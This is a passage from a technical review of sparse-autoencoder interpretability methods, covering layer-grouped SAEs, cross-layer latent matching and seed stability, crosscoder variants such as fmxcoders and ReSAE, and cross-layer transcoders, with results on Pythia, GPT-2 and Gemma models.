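For the first 11 layers of Pythia-160M, a single group has an AMAD of 0.450, five groups have 0.231 and six have 0.179. The rule therefore gives six groups: layers 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. In the two larger models, the groups contain two to four layers. The method is closer to sharing a dictionary among neighboring layers than to using one for the whole model.

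The threshold is also less strict than it appears, because a group with only one layer has a maximum distance of zero, which lowers the average. In Pythia-160M, the five pairs have an average distance of about 0.215, or 39 degrees. The distances also come from raw vectors, so a large offset shared by all tokens would make the layers look closer than their features are.

### What grouping saves and what it costs

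The total cost of training G SAEs is

A + G × T,

where A is the cost of running the language model to collect its activations and T is the cost of training one SAE. For Pythia-160M, Ghilardi and colleagues estimate 1.34 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with a dedicated SAE for each layer and 0.77 × 10¹⁸ with six group SAEs, so grouping saves

(1.34 − 0.77) / 1.34 ≈ 42.5%.

Going from 11 SAEs to 6 would save 45% if A were zero, but the actual saving is smaller because the model has to run either way. The savings were 53.3% for Pythia-410M and 53.7% for Pythia-1B.

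A group SAE takes no more compute to train than an SAE dedicated to one layer because both train on one billion vectors. Each of the group SAE's vectors comes from a randomly chosen layer in its group, so in a group of four, each layer contributes about 250 million. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues instead trains on every layer's vector for every token.

SAEs trained on the chosen groups had an FVU about 0.015 higher than dedicated SAEs in all three models, and their loss increase in the splice test was about 0.62 percentage points higher. Both measures worsened faster once AMAD rose above 0.2, and a single SAE for all the layers did worst. Automated tests of how well a language model could explain the latents followed the same pattern, with little difference between group and dedicated SAEs when AMAD was below 0.2.

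Ghilardi and colleagues also compared their groups with two alternatives that took the same compute to train. One had the same number of groups, but of nearly equal size. The other kept a dedicated SAE for every layer but gave each one roughly half as many latents or fewer. The distance-based groups always beat the smaller SAEs, and they beat the evenly sized groups except in one case on Pythia-160M. That exception probably means little, because dividing 11 layers evenly into six groups also gives five pairs and one single layer, so the two methods could differ only in which layer was left alone.

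The comparison with smaller SAEs is the best evidence for sharing, since it shows that sharing latents can work better than having fewer of them when training compute is fixed. A third way to save the same amount of compute would be to train full-sized dedicated SAEs on fewer tokens. If those did as well as the group SAEs, the saving would come from shorter training and not from sharing.

The 0.2 threshold needs testing on other models. Ghilardi and colleagues chose it after seeing where performance began to drop in three Pythia models, and evaluated it on the same three. They list Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral as models still to try. The multi-layer SAE had its highest FVU on Gemma and Llama.

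One SAE for all layers did comparatively badly here, but Lawson and colleagues found that it matched dedicated SAEs. The difference may come from the size of the SAEs and how much data they were trained on. For Pythia-160M, Lawson and colleagues' SAE had 49,152 latents and trained on a billion vectors from each layer, while Ghilardi and colleagues' had 12,288 latents and trained on a billion vectors in total. The 2024 version, with a different activation function and 6,144 latents, reported that a single SAE did not dramatically harm reconstruction, so how much reconstruction suffers isn't settled. A tied dictionary can probably cover many layers if it is large enough and trains for long enough, but then it saves much less compute.

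The Group SAE results don't show whether a latent stays active across layers on a given token. Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents usually peaked at one layer of their group but were also active at neighboring layers, especially in larger models. Like the pooled spread in Lawson and colleagues' work, this result combines many tokens, so a latent could be active at both layers of a pair without ever firing at both on the same token.

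### The last layer

Ghilardi and colleagues left the last layer out of their groups because its angular distance from every other layer was large. Lawson and colleagues included it in training but excluded it from their comparison with dedicated SAEs. They reasoned that its activations represent only the model's prediction of the next token, while earlier layers also hold intermediate results. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found a related change in the last few layers, where the space spanned by the most frequently active latents differs sharply from that of earlier layers. Anyone monitoring the last layer should therefore plan on a dedicated SAE for it, and may need one for the layers just before it too.

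## Do features learned separately at each layer match up?

A tied dictionary forces layers to share latents. Researchers can instead train a separate SAE at each layer and then check whether the latents match. The training objective doesn't reward matches between these SAEs, so a close match is good evidence that two layers share a feature. The lack of a match is harder to interpret, because either the model changed the feature or one of the SAEs failed to learn it.

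### Pairing latents with a permutation

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 at layer 5 has no special relation to latent 12 at layer 6. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which reorders one layer's latents to bring the two dictionaries as close together as possible. If aᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i at the first layer and bπ(i) is the direction of its partner at the second, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimizes

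‖a₁ − bπ(1)‖² + ‖a₂ − bπ(2)‖² + …

Each term equals ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. The squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing, so minimizing the distance means maximizing the sum of the dot products. Standard algorithms can do this without running any text through the model. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights in the distance, although decoder directions alone worked about as well.

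Balagansky and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs, in which each latent stays at zero unless its score exceeds that latent's threshold θ. The thresholds rise with depth as residual stream vectors get longer, but the decoder directions all have similar lengths. Before matching latents, the researchers therefore multiplied each latent's decoder direction by θ and divided its encoder weights by θ. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but two latents must then be similar in scale as well as direction to count as close.

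They judged the pairs by giving a language model the published labels of both latents and asking whether the labels meant the same thing. Almost no pairs in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, received the top rating, but the share began to rise after layer 10. Starting from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually with distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers.

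Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the early failures on uneven sparsity across layers. On average, 141 latents are active at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and choosing SAEs with more similar counts improved the matching. But the average varies only from 68 to 73 between layers 5 and 9, so uneven sparsity can't easily explain the low ratings there. They also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make a short label a poor summary.

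They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, replaced each latent with its partner and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. This is weak evidence for the pairing, since removing a single middle layer usually does little harm. In a closer test on layers 20 and 21, replacing the latents did more harm than passing on layer 20's own reconstruction.

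### Tracing a latent backward

A one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, even if nothing at the other layer resembles it. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one requirement in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They take a latent's decoder direction at a layer's output and find the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity in each of three other SAEs: those for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP's output and the attention block's output.

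The three cosines suggest where the latent came from. If only the residual stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature along unchanged. If the MLP or attention block also has a close match, that block probably processed the feature. If a block has a close match but the residual stream doesn't, the feature may be new. Sometimes all three cosines are low, and the method can't explain the latent. Repeating the search from each predecessor gives a flow graph that traces the latent back through the model.

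Laptev and colleagues found three zones of layers in Gemma 2 2B. The origins of latents were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5, and some latents had no active predecessor. The mix of origins was fairly stable from layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, more latents came from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. This pattern is consistent with the SAE Match ratings, which were also better in later layers.

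Laptev and colleagues then removed a predecessor's contribution from the model's activations and checked whether the later latent switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the most similar predecessor than when they removed one chosen at random from the five most similar, although the choice made little difference for MLP and attention predecessors. The result is partly automatic for the residual stream, because subtracting a vector along some direction lowers the next layer's activations along that direction, whatever the two latents represent.

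Both methods rely on direction, so, like a tied dictionary, they can't follow a feature that turns sharply between two layers.

### How many latents have a match at the next layer?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted the latents that have no close match one layer later, meaning no latent with a cosine of at least 0.3:

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
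|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later steps | about 30–40% | under 5% |

(For the later steps in GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues report that 60–70% of latents persist, so the figure in the table is the remainder.)

In both models, the dictionaries change most between the first two layers. Cho and colleagues think this is because layer 0 mainly encodes which token is present, before attention has brought in much context. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the latents that respond to a single word and its variants are at layer 0. The large early change is also consistent with the removal experiments, in which the first layer was the one that models could not work without.

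The threshold of 0.3 is three times the average similarity of random pairs, so that average is about 0.1. But a best match is the highest of thousands of cosines, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of thousands of random pairs. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and these SAEs have 24,576 latents per layer. If the directions were random apart from this average similarity of 0.1, the best match would have a cosine of roughly 0.23. Chance matches should therefore be uncommon at 0.3, but the margin is small.

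A cosine of 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees) is a very lenient threshold for calling two latents the same. Different latents within Lawson and colleagues' Pythia-70m dictionary were often nearly that similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a matched pair with a mean alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, where one latent's label was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. Most layer-0 latents failed even this lenient test, which strengthens the evidence for the early break. But the leniency also makes the later matches in Gemma less convincing, and could explain why SAE Match found so few shared meanings before layer 10 in the same model.

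Very closely matched features tend to have similar meanings. Cho and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each pair's similarity lay above that of random pairs, and used a text-similarity score to compare the pair's labels. In GPT-2 small, pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance had an average label similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs less than 5 above. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Most of the very close pairs in GPT-2 small were latents for proper names such as "Cruz" and "Scott", so the result may not extend to more abstract features.

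### A much lower count in biology models

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found far fewer matches in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer. Geneformer takes the genes active in a cell as input, much as a language model takes words. Only 2–3% of the latents at any layer matched one at the adjacent layer. The share of layer 0 latents with a match was 2.5% at layer 1, 0.2% at layer 8 and zero from layer 12 on.

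Kendiukhov required a cosine above 0.7 (an angle of less than 46 degrees), so the result isn't comparable with Cho and colleagues' counts. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 would count as matched in their study but not in Kendiukhov's.

The layers of Geneformer are still closely connected. Kendiukhov also looked for pairs of latents, five or six layers apart, that fired together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had at least one such partner. This is an easy test, since one partner among 4,608 is enough and a rarely active latent can qualify through a few coincidences. Firing together doesn't make two latents the same feature, either. One of the strongest links was between a latent for mTORC1 regulation, a process that controls cell growth, and a later latent for autophagy, a different process that mTORC1 influences.

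### How much would match if nothing had changed?

Two SAEs trained on the same layer also disagree, so none of these counts can be attributed to the model without a control. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

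The model was identical in each comparison, so the SAEs caused every missing match. Even if only 42% of latents matched between layers 5 and 6 by the same standard, the features might not have changed at all.

A simple correction is to compare the two rates. If a share s of latents match a second SAE at the same layer, and a share c match an SAE at the next layer, then

1 − c/s

is a rough estimate of how many reproducible latents the model itself changed. Suppose s is 42% and c is 30%. Although 70% of latents have no match at the next layer, the estimated loss due to the model is only about 29%. This assumes that all the SAEs have the same size, sparsity and training, and that every comparison uses different seeds.

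The last condition makes the Gemma results harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they argue that SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. The shared seed didn't keep the latents in the same order, since Balagansky and colleagues found a high error when they paired latents by number, but it could still have led SAEs at neighboring layers to similar solutions. Cho and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, so the shared seed may partly explain their low counts of unmatched latents in later layers. It can't explain the break at the first step, because it should have made matches more common.

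The number of matches also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, counting matches by Paulo and Belrose's standard. For a BatchTopK SAE, 2.2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at these smaller token counts, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE has trained on enough data for matching.

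Kendiukhov's Geneformer SAEs were trained on one million activation vectors per layer for five passes, so the 2–3% match rate could be mostly an effect of short training. But Kendiukhov's SAEs had only 4,608 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more. Training a second SAE on any one layer of Geneformer and comparing it with the first would show how much of the mismatch is due to the model.

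### Which latents come back?

Some latents reappear consistently across SAEs trained from different seeds, while others rarely do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and recorded how often each latent reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

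Stable latents fired more than twice as often as unstable ones. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capitalization or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

When Gerasimov and colleagues compared neighboring layers of GPT-2, most of the matches were among stable latents. Many latents without a match at the next layer might therefore also have had no match in another dictionary trained on their own layer. Stability increased with depth, which could explain some of the improvement in matching at later layers.

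Together, though, the unstable latents span nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. If several features lie in one plane, one SAE may describe the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another with directions at 45 and 135. No direction in one SAE then has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, even though both describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

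Comparing whole subspaces should therefore be less sensitive to the seed than comparing single latents. Cho and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary, using a score that equals 1 for identical subspaces. Layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small scored 0.26, barely above the roughly 0.22 expected for two random subspaces of that size, while later pairs of adjacent layers scored above 0.9. The early break in GPT-2 is therefore probably a real change in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the first pair of layers scored 0.23, and the average from layer 5 on was only 0.51, so its later layers may differ more than the match counts suggest.

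The number of active latents also strongly affects stability across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and counted the latents that had a match in both other runs. The share was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. Researchers who used different sparsity at different layers could easily mistake this effect for a change in the model.

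Lim and colleagues also checked that their matches were real. When they randomly rotated one dictionary, no pair reached 0.7. Matched latents tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

Training several SAEs per layer takes a lot of compute, but a single run may be enough to identify the stable latents. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of one run. The most predictive statistic was how close a latent's ten nearest neighbors are in its own dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, latents in crowded regions were more stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the predictor ranked them correctly 87% of the time. A researcher could use it to limit a comparison between layers to latents that are likely to be reproducible, although they tested it at only one layer of each model.

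## Can a feature stay the same while its direction changes?

Unlike a tied dictionary, a crosscoder can track a feature whose direction changes between layers, so researchers can use crosscoders to measure this drift. The measurements so far suggest that drift is common, but they can't always distinguish one feature changing direction from two different features that fire on the same inputs.

### How a crosscoder works

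A crosscoder takes a token's activation vectors from all L layers at once, x(1) to x(L). Each layer has its own encoder matrix E(ℓ). The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together with a learned offset b, then sets negative totals to zero. This gives one list of latent activations for the whole model:

z = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + E(2)x(2) + … + E(L)x(L) + b)

Each layer also has its own decoder D(ℓ), which reconstructs that layer from the same list:

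x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)z + b(ℓ)

Latent i's direction at layer ℓ is dᵢ(ℓ), the i-th column of D(ℓ). The length of this column is the latent's decoder norm at that layer. A latent contributes almost nothing at layers where its norm is near zero, so it can belong to a few layers or to many.

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps the activations sparse:

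loss = Σℓ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖)

The penalty multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder norms. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining all of a latent's directions into one long vector and using its length in the sparsity penalty. They preferred the sum of the norms at each layer because it makes the loss comparable with that of dedicated SAEs and brings out latents specific to certain layers. Suppose a latent has norm 1 at each of 18 layers. The sum gives a penalty of 18 per unit of activation, the same as for 18 latents in 18 dedicated SAEs. The length of the long vector would give a penalty of only √18, or about 4.2, so sharing a latent across layers would greatly reduce the penalty whether or not the layers had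 anything in common.

The discount would also encourage false merges. If one feature exists only at layer 5, another exists only at layer 15, and they usually fire together, the penalty is 2 for two separate latents but √2 ≈ 1.4 for a merged latent. With the sum, the penalty is 2 either way. However, the long-vector version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

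### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and compared them with sets of 18 SAEs, one for each layer. They rescaled each layer's activations beforehand so that every layer counted about equally in the loss.

For the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss. Sharing a latent between layers does not reduce the penalty, so the improvement suggests that many features persist across layers.

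The comparison reverses when compute is the limit. A crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F latents each, so for the same compute the SAEs can have 18 times as many latents in total. At large compute budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as dedicated SAEs to reach the same loss.

Crosscoders had their clearest advantage in describing the whole model at once, with far fewer active latents across all 18 layers than dedicated per-layer SAEs at the same reconstruction error. This is partly because a persistent feature is counted once per layer in the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping SAE latents that fire together could in theory achieve the same reduction. They expect this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random. The later finding that SAEs with different seeds often learn different latents supports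 their expectation.

### How far do directions drift?

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had a decoder norm that peaked at one layer and fell at earlier and later layers. For some the fall was abrupt, but for many it was gradual, and the norm was still substantial at most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise doesn't prove that several layers compute the feature jointly, since one layer could produce it and the next could amplify it.

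Lindsey and colleagues then compared each latent's direction at different layers. Directions were much more stable than chance, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. The pattern varied a lot between latents. One changed direction at about the same rate as it faded, another kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. They presented these results as preliminary and showed plots but gave no average amount of drift.

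A method that doesn't use dictionaries gives more precise evidence. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, through 29 language models. For each concept, Henry used pairs of sentences in which only one expressed it. The concept's direction at each layer was the difference between the average activation vectors of the sentences that expressed it and those that didn't. Henry then divided the layers into regions, each around a peak in how well these two groups separate, and compared the directions at the start and end of each concept's main region.

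The average cosine was 0.285, or about 73 degrees, while estimation error alone would give about 0.970. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs. This is strong evidence that directions move. But a region usually starts where the two groups are hardest to separate, so the starting direction may describe the concept poorly. The measured change may therefore be larger than the change in a well-formed feature.

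Neither method can fully separate a change in direction from a change in content. Henry's directions combine every feature that differs between the two groups of sentences. If the groups differ mostly in vocabulary at layer 5 and in tone at layer 15, the combined direction changes even if no individual feature's direction does. Similarly, one crosscoder latent could stand for the word "Paris" in early layers and for the French capital in later ones. If both features fire on the same tokens, the crosscoder's training objective doesn't favor separating them.

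*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says crosscoders can distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. A change in decoder direction alone isn't enough to make that distinction. A better test would be to add a latent's layer-5 direction to the residual stream and let the model run. If the resulting change at layer 15 points along the latent's layer-15 direction, the model carries the feature from one direction to the other.

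### Before and after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues investigated one possible cause of drift by training a crosscoder on both sides of an MLP. The encoder reads only the residual stream before the MLP, and the decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those present in both.

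The latents found only in the output seem to be new features that the MLP computes, often more abstract than the features they come from. One fires on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular". Its strongest inputs are latents for individual words of this kind.

For latents present both before the MLP and in its output, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied a lot between latents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features with the same content but in a different direction. Repeated over many layers, this would make the features' directions drift.

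A feature can drift in this way and still be present along its old direction. Suppose a feature starts with 1 unit along some direction, and each of the next eight MLPs adds half a unit along a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The feature's length grows to √(1 + 8 × 0.25) = √3, and the cosine between its old and new directions falls to 1/√3, or 0.58. The original unit is still there, so a detector set on the old direction would still find the feature, unless other features have added too much interference.

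If the MLPs subtract the old component as they write the new one, the cosine can fall by the same amount and the alarm would not work. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could undo any rescaling of the layers and then measure how much of the latent's later decoder direction still lies along its earlier one.

### Restricting which layers a latent can use

In the standard crosscoder, every latent reads from and writes to all layers. This takes a lot of compute, and it lets information from a late layer affect the reconstruction of an early one, although nothing flows backward through the model itself. Researchers have therefore tried several restricted versions.

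| Design | A latent reads | A latent writes to | Result in Lindsey and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAE | one layer | the same layer | lowest loss for a given amount of compute |
| Standard crosscoder | all layers | all layers | lowest loss for a given number of latents |
| Windowed crosscoder | a few neighboring layers | the same layers | no better than a smaller standard crosscoder trained with the same compute |
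| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones | compute efficiency between the SAEs and the standard crosscoder, but needs 3 to 4 times as many latents as the latter |

The windowed version was meant to keep most of the benefit with less compute. But as Lindsey and colleagues widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss changed fairly steadily, and no width was clearly the best compromise. This fits the finding that many latents fade gradually over the whole model.

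Most of the weakly causal version's computation happens in the decoders, and most of its latents are inactive on any given token. Lindsey and colleagues expect that software skipping the inactive latents could train it with less compute than dedicated SAEs need to reach the same loss.

Google DeepMind chose the weakly causal version for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and has about 64,000 to 1 million latents. For the two smallest models, the collection also includes cross-layer transcoders covering every layer. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025, partly to help researchers understand multi-step computations.

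McDougall and colleagues started each multi-layer dictionary from latents already learned by SAEs trained on single layers. At first they combined latents from several layers, but many represented nearly the same concept. They then went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onward, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE. The directions changed during training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs, although training that starts from those latents may also just stay near them.

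They still list matching persistent features between adjacent layers as an open problem, and suggest multi-layer dictionaries as one way to study it.

### Do the latents really depend on many layers?

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) argues that decoder norms show where a latent writes but not which layers make it fire. A latent with a high decoder norm at eight layers can therefore look like a feature that all eight share without being one.

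They measured both on crosscoders covering eight middle layers of four language models. The norm coherence of a latent is the sum of its decoder norms divided by the largest one. It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all of them. Functional coherence has the same form but replaces each norm with S(ℓ), the average relative change in the latent's activation when the researchers set layer ℓ's input to zero:

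functional coherence = (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(8)) / max S(ℓ)

If removing layer 3 changes a latent's activation by 80%, and removing each of the other seven layers changes it by 10%, the latent's functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9.

In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. So the typical latent wrote to nearly all the layers but depended mostly on one or two.

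Low functional coherence shows that a latent doesn't detect whether the feature is present at the other layers. Demou and colleagues also consider it a failure to learn cross-layer features, but that conclusion may be too strong. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every latent has a functional coherence of 1 by design, yet it can correctly represent a feature that persists through many later layers. If a feature is present at eight layers, reading it from the clearest one may be enough.

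Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. First, it factorizes the weights. A standard crosscoder can learn unrelated directions for the same latent at different layers. In an fmxcoder, each latent has one small matrix shared across all layers, and each layer has one small matrix shared across all latents. The weights are the product of these matrices and a third set, so the directions of different latents have to change between layers in related ways. Demou and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same as in the standard crosscoder.

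The other change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct every layer. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favors latents that can use several layers.

To test whether the latents were useful, Demou and colleagues used a small number of them to classify texts in six ways, including by topic, language and sentiment. The average F1 scores were:

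| Model | Dedicated SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized only | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions of the fmxcoder beat the standard crosscoder by a wide margin, and their squared reconstruction error was about 25% to 50% lower. A language model judged that the masked version had 3 to 13 times as many latents with a coherent meaning as the standard crosscoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the masked version had 3,319 such latents out of 16,384, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder.

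These gains don't show that latents are better when they depend on more layers. In Pythia-410M, combining factorization and masking roughly doubled functional coherence, but factorization alone did not raise it. Yet the factorized version without masking had the highest F1 score in all four models. Most of the improvement in classification therefore seems to come from making the directions at different layers related, and adding masking removes some of it. The latents with the highest functional coherence did have more abstract meanings, such as US states or verbs of advocacy, while those with the lowest responded to things like digits and closing braces.

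The standard crosscoder also reconstructed activations worse than dedicated SAEs in this study, which seems to contradict the 18-layer experiment. But Demou and colleagues trained the crosscoder and the SAEs with the same hyperparameters. If each SAE also had 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, the eight SAEs together had 131,072 latents with 512 active. Lindsey and colleagues found an advantage for crosscoders when the total number of latents was equal. Each model's results also come from a single training run, so small differences between variants may not be reliable.

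### A dictionary for what is new at each layer

Demou and colleagues try to make more latents span several layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, take nearly the opposite approach and remove what the layers have in common before training the dictionaries. For an earlier layer a and a later layer b, they fit a linear map A and an offset c that predict the later activations as well as possible. They then train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

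r = x(b) − (A x(a) + c)

To reconstruct the later layer, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder, r̂:

x̂(b) = A x̂(a) + c + r̂

This method also allows features to change direction. If an early latent has direction d at layer a, its contribution at layer b points along Ad. The later SAE needs a latent for that feature only if the feature changes in a way the map doesn't predict. But the same map has to work for every feature, whereas a standard crosscoder can change each feature's direction separately.

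Poduval and colleagues compared these residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B and up to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia, ReSAEs explained less of the variance at every sparsity level, 78.0% to 86.4% compared with 82.3% to 90.2%. But when they replaced all the selected layers of Gemma at once, so that each replacement affected the layers after it, ReSAEs damaged the model's predictions about half as much, raising cross-entropy loss by 0.74 to 1.09 compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when very few latents were active, but ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents per layer.

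Explained variance is again a poor guide to how well a dictionary preserves the model's behavior. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because an ordinary SAE reconstructs its layer from only its own active latents, while a ReSAE also uses those of every earlier selected layer, carried forward by the maps. At the last of the seven selected layers in Gemma, a ReSAE uses about 1,120 active latents instead of 160. Comparing ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs that have more active latents at later layers would show how much this matters.

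ReSAE latents were usually better than ordinary SAE latents for classifying text. In Gemma, the best single latent averaged 84.0% accuracy for ReSAEs, compared with 78.6% for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ReSAE latents were usually worse for removing an irrelevant attribute from a classifier without damaging the classifier. With 160 active latents per layer and latents removed at all four layers, the score was −0.124 for ReSAEs and −0.013 for ordinary SAEs.

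A linear map can remove features that a later layer newly computed, because it removes anything it can predict, whether or not the model carried it forward. For example, if a later layer computes "animal" from "dog", "cat" and other earlier features, a weighted sum of those features may predict "animal" well. Little of "animal" would then be left in the remainder, and the later dictionary might have no latent for it. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful predictor could remove information that matters for interpretation, but they don't settle how much to remove.

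Poduval and colleagues' method and Demou and colleagues' method both beat dedicated SAEs at classification in Pythia-1.4B. The two groups used different layers, dictionary sizes and scores, so their results don't show which method is better.

### Present, but at which layer?

A crosscoder latent's activation shows that a concept is present somewhere in the model, but not at which layers. Latent i contributes zᵢdᵢ(ℓ) at layer ℓ, where zᵢ is its activation and dᵢ(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer. The decoder norms are the same for every input, so the latent's strength at layer 5 relative to layer 15 doesn't change from one input to another.

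A model may recognize a dog at layer 3 when the token is "dog", but only at layer 12 when the token is "it", because it must first resolve what "it" refers to. A single crosscoder latent can't represent both cases accurately. The multi-layer SAE results suggest this problem could be common, since those latents were typically active at different layers for different tokens.

A weakly causal crosscoder gives more information, because each latent reads from a known layer. If a latent fires, its input was present at that layer. But the latent can't show that the feature disappeared at a later layer on a particular token, because it writes to the later layers in the same proportions every time it fires.

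A monitor that uses the standard design also can't compute any latents until the last layer has run, so it can't use them to stop or change a computation halfway through. To find out where a feature is present, a researcher needs to examine the layers individually, for example with dedicated SAEs.

### Can a cross-layer dictionary skip steps?

A crosscoder describes what a model represents, whereas cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs, are meant for tracing circuits. With one set of latents a(ℓ) for each layer, and y(ℓ) for the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, Ameisen and colleagues define them as

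a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. D(1→ℓ) is the decoder through which the first layer's latents contribute to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and the other decoders do the same for later layers' latents.

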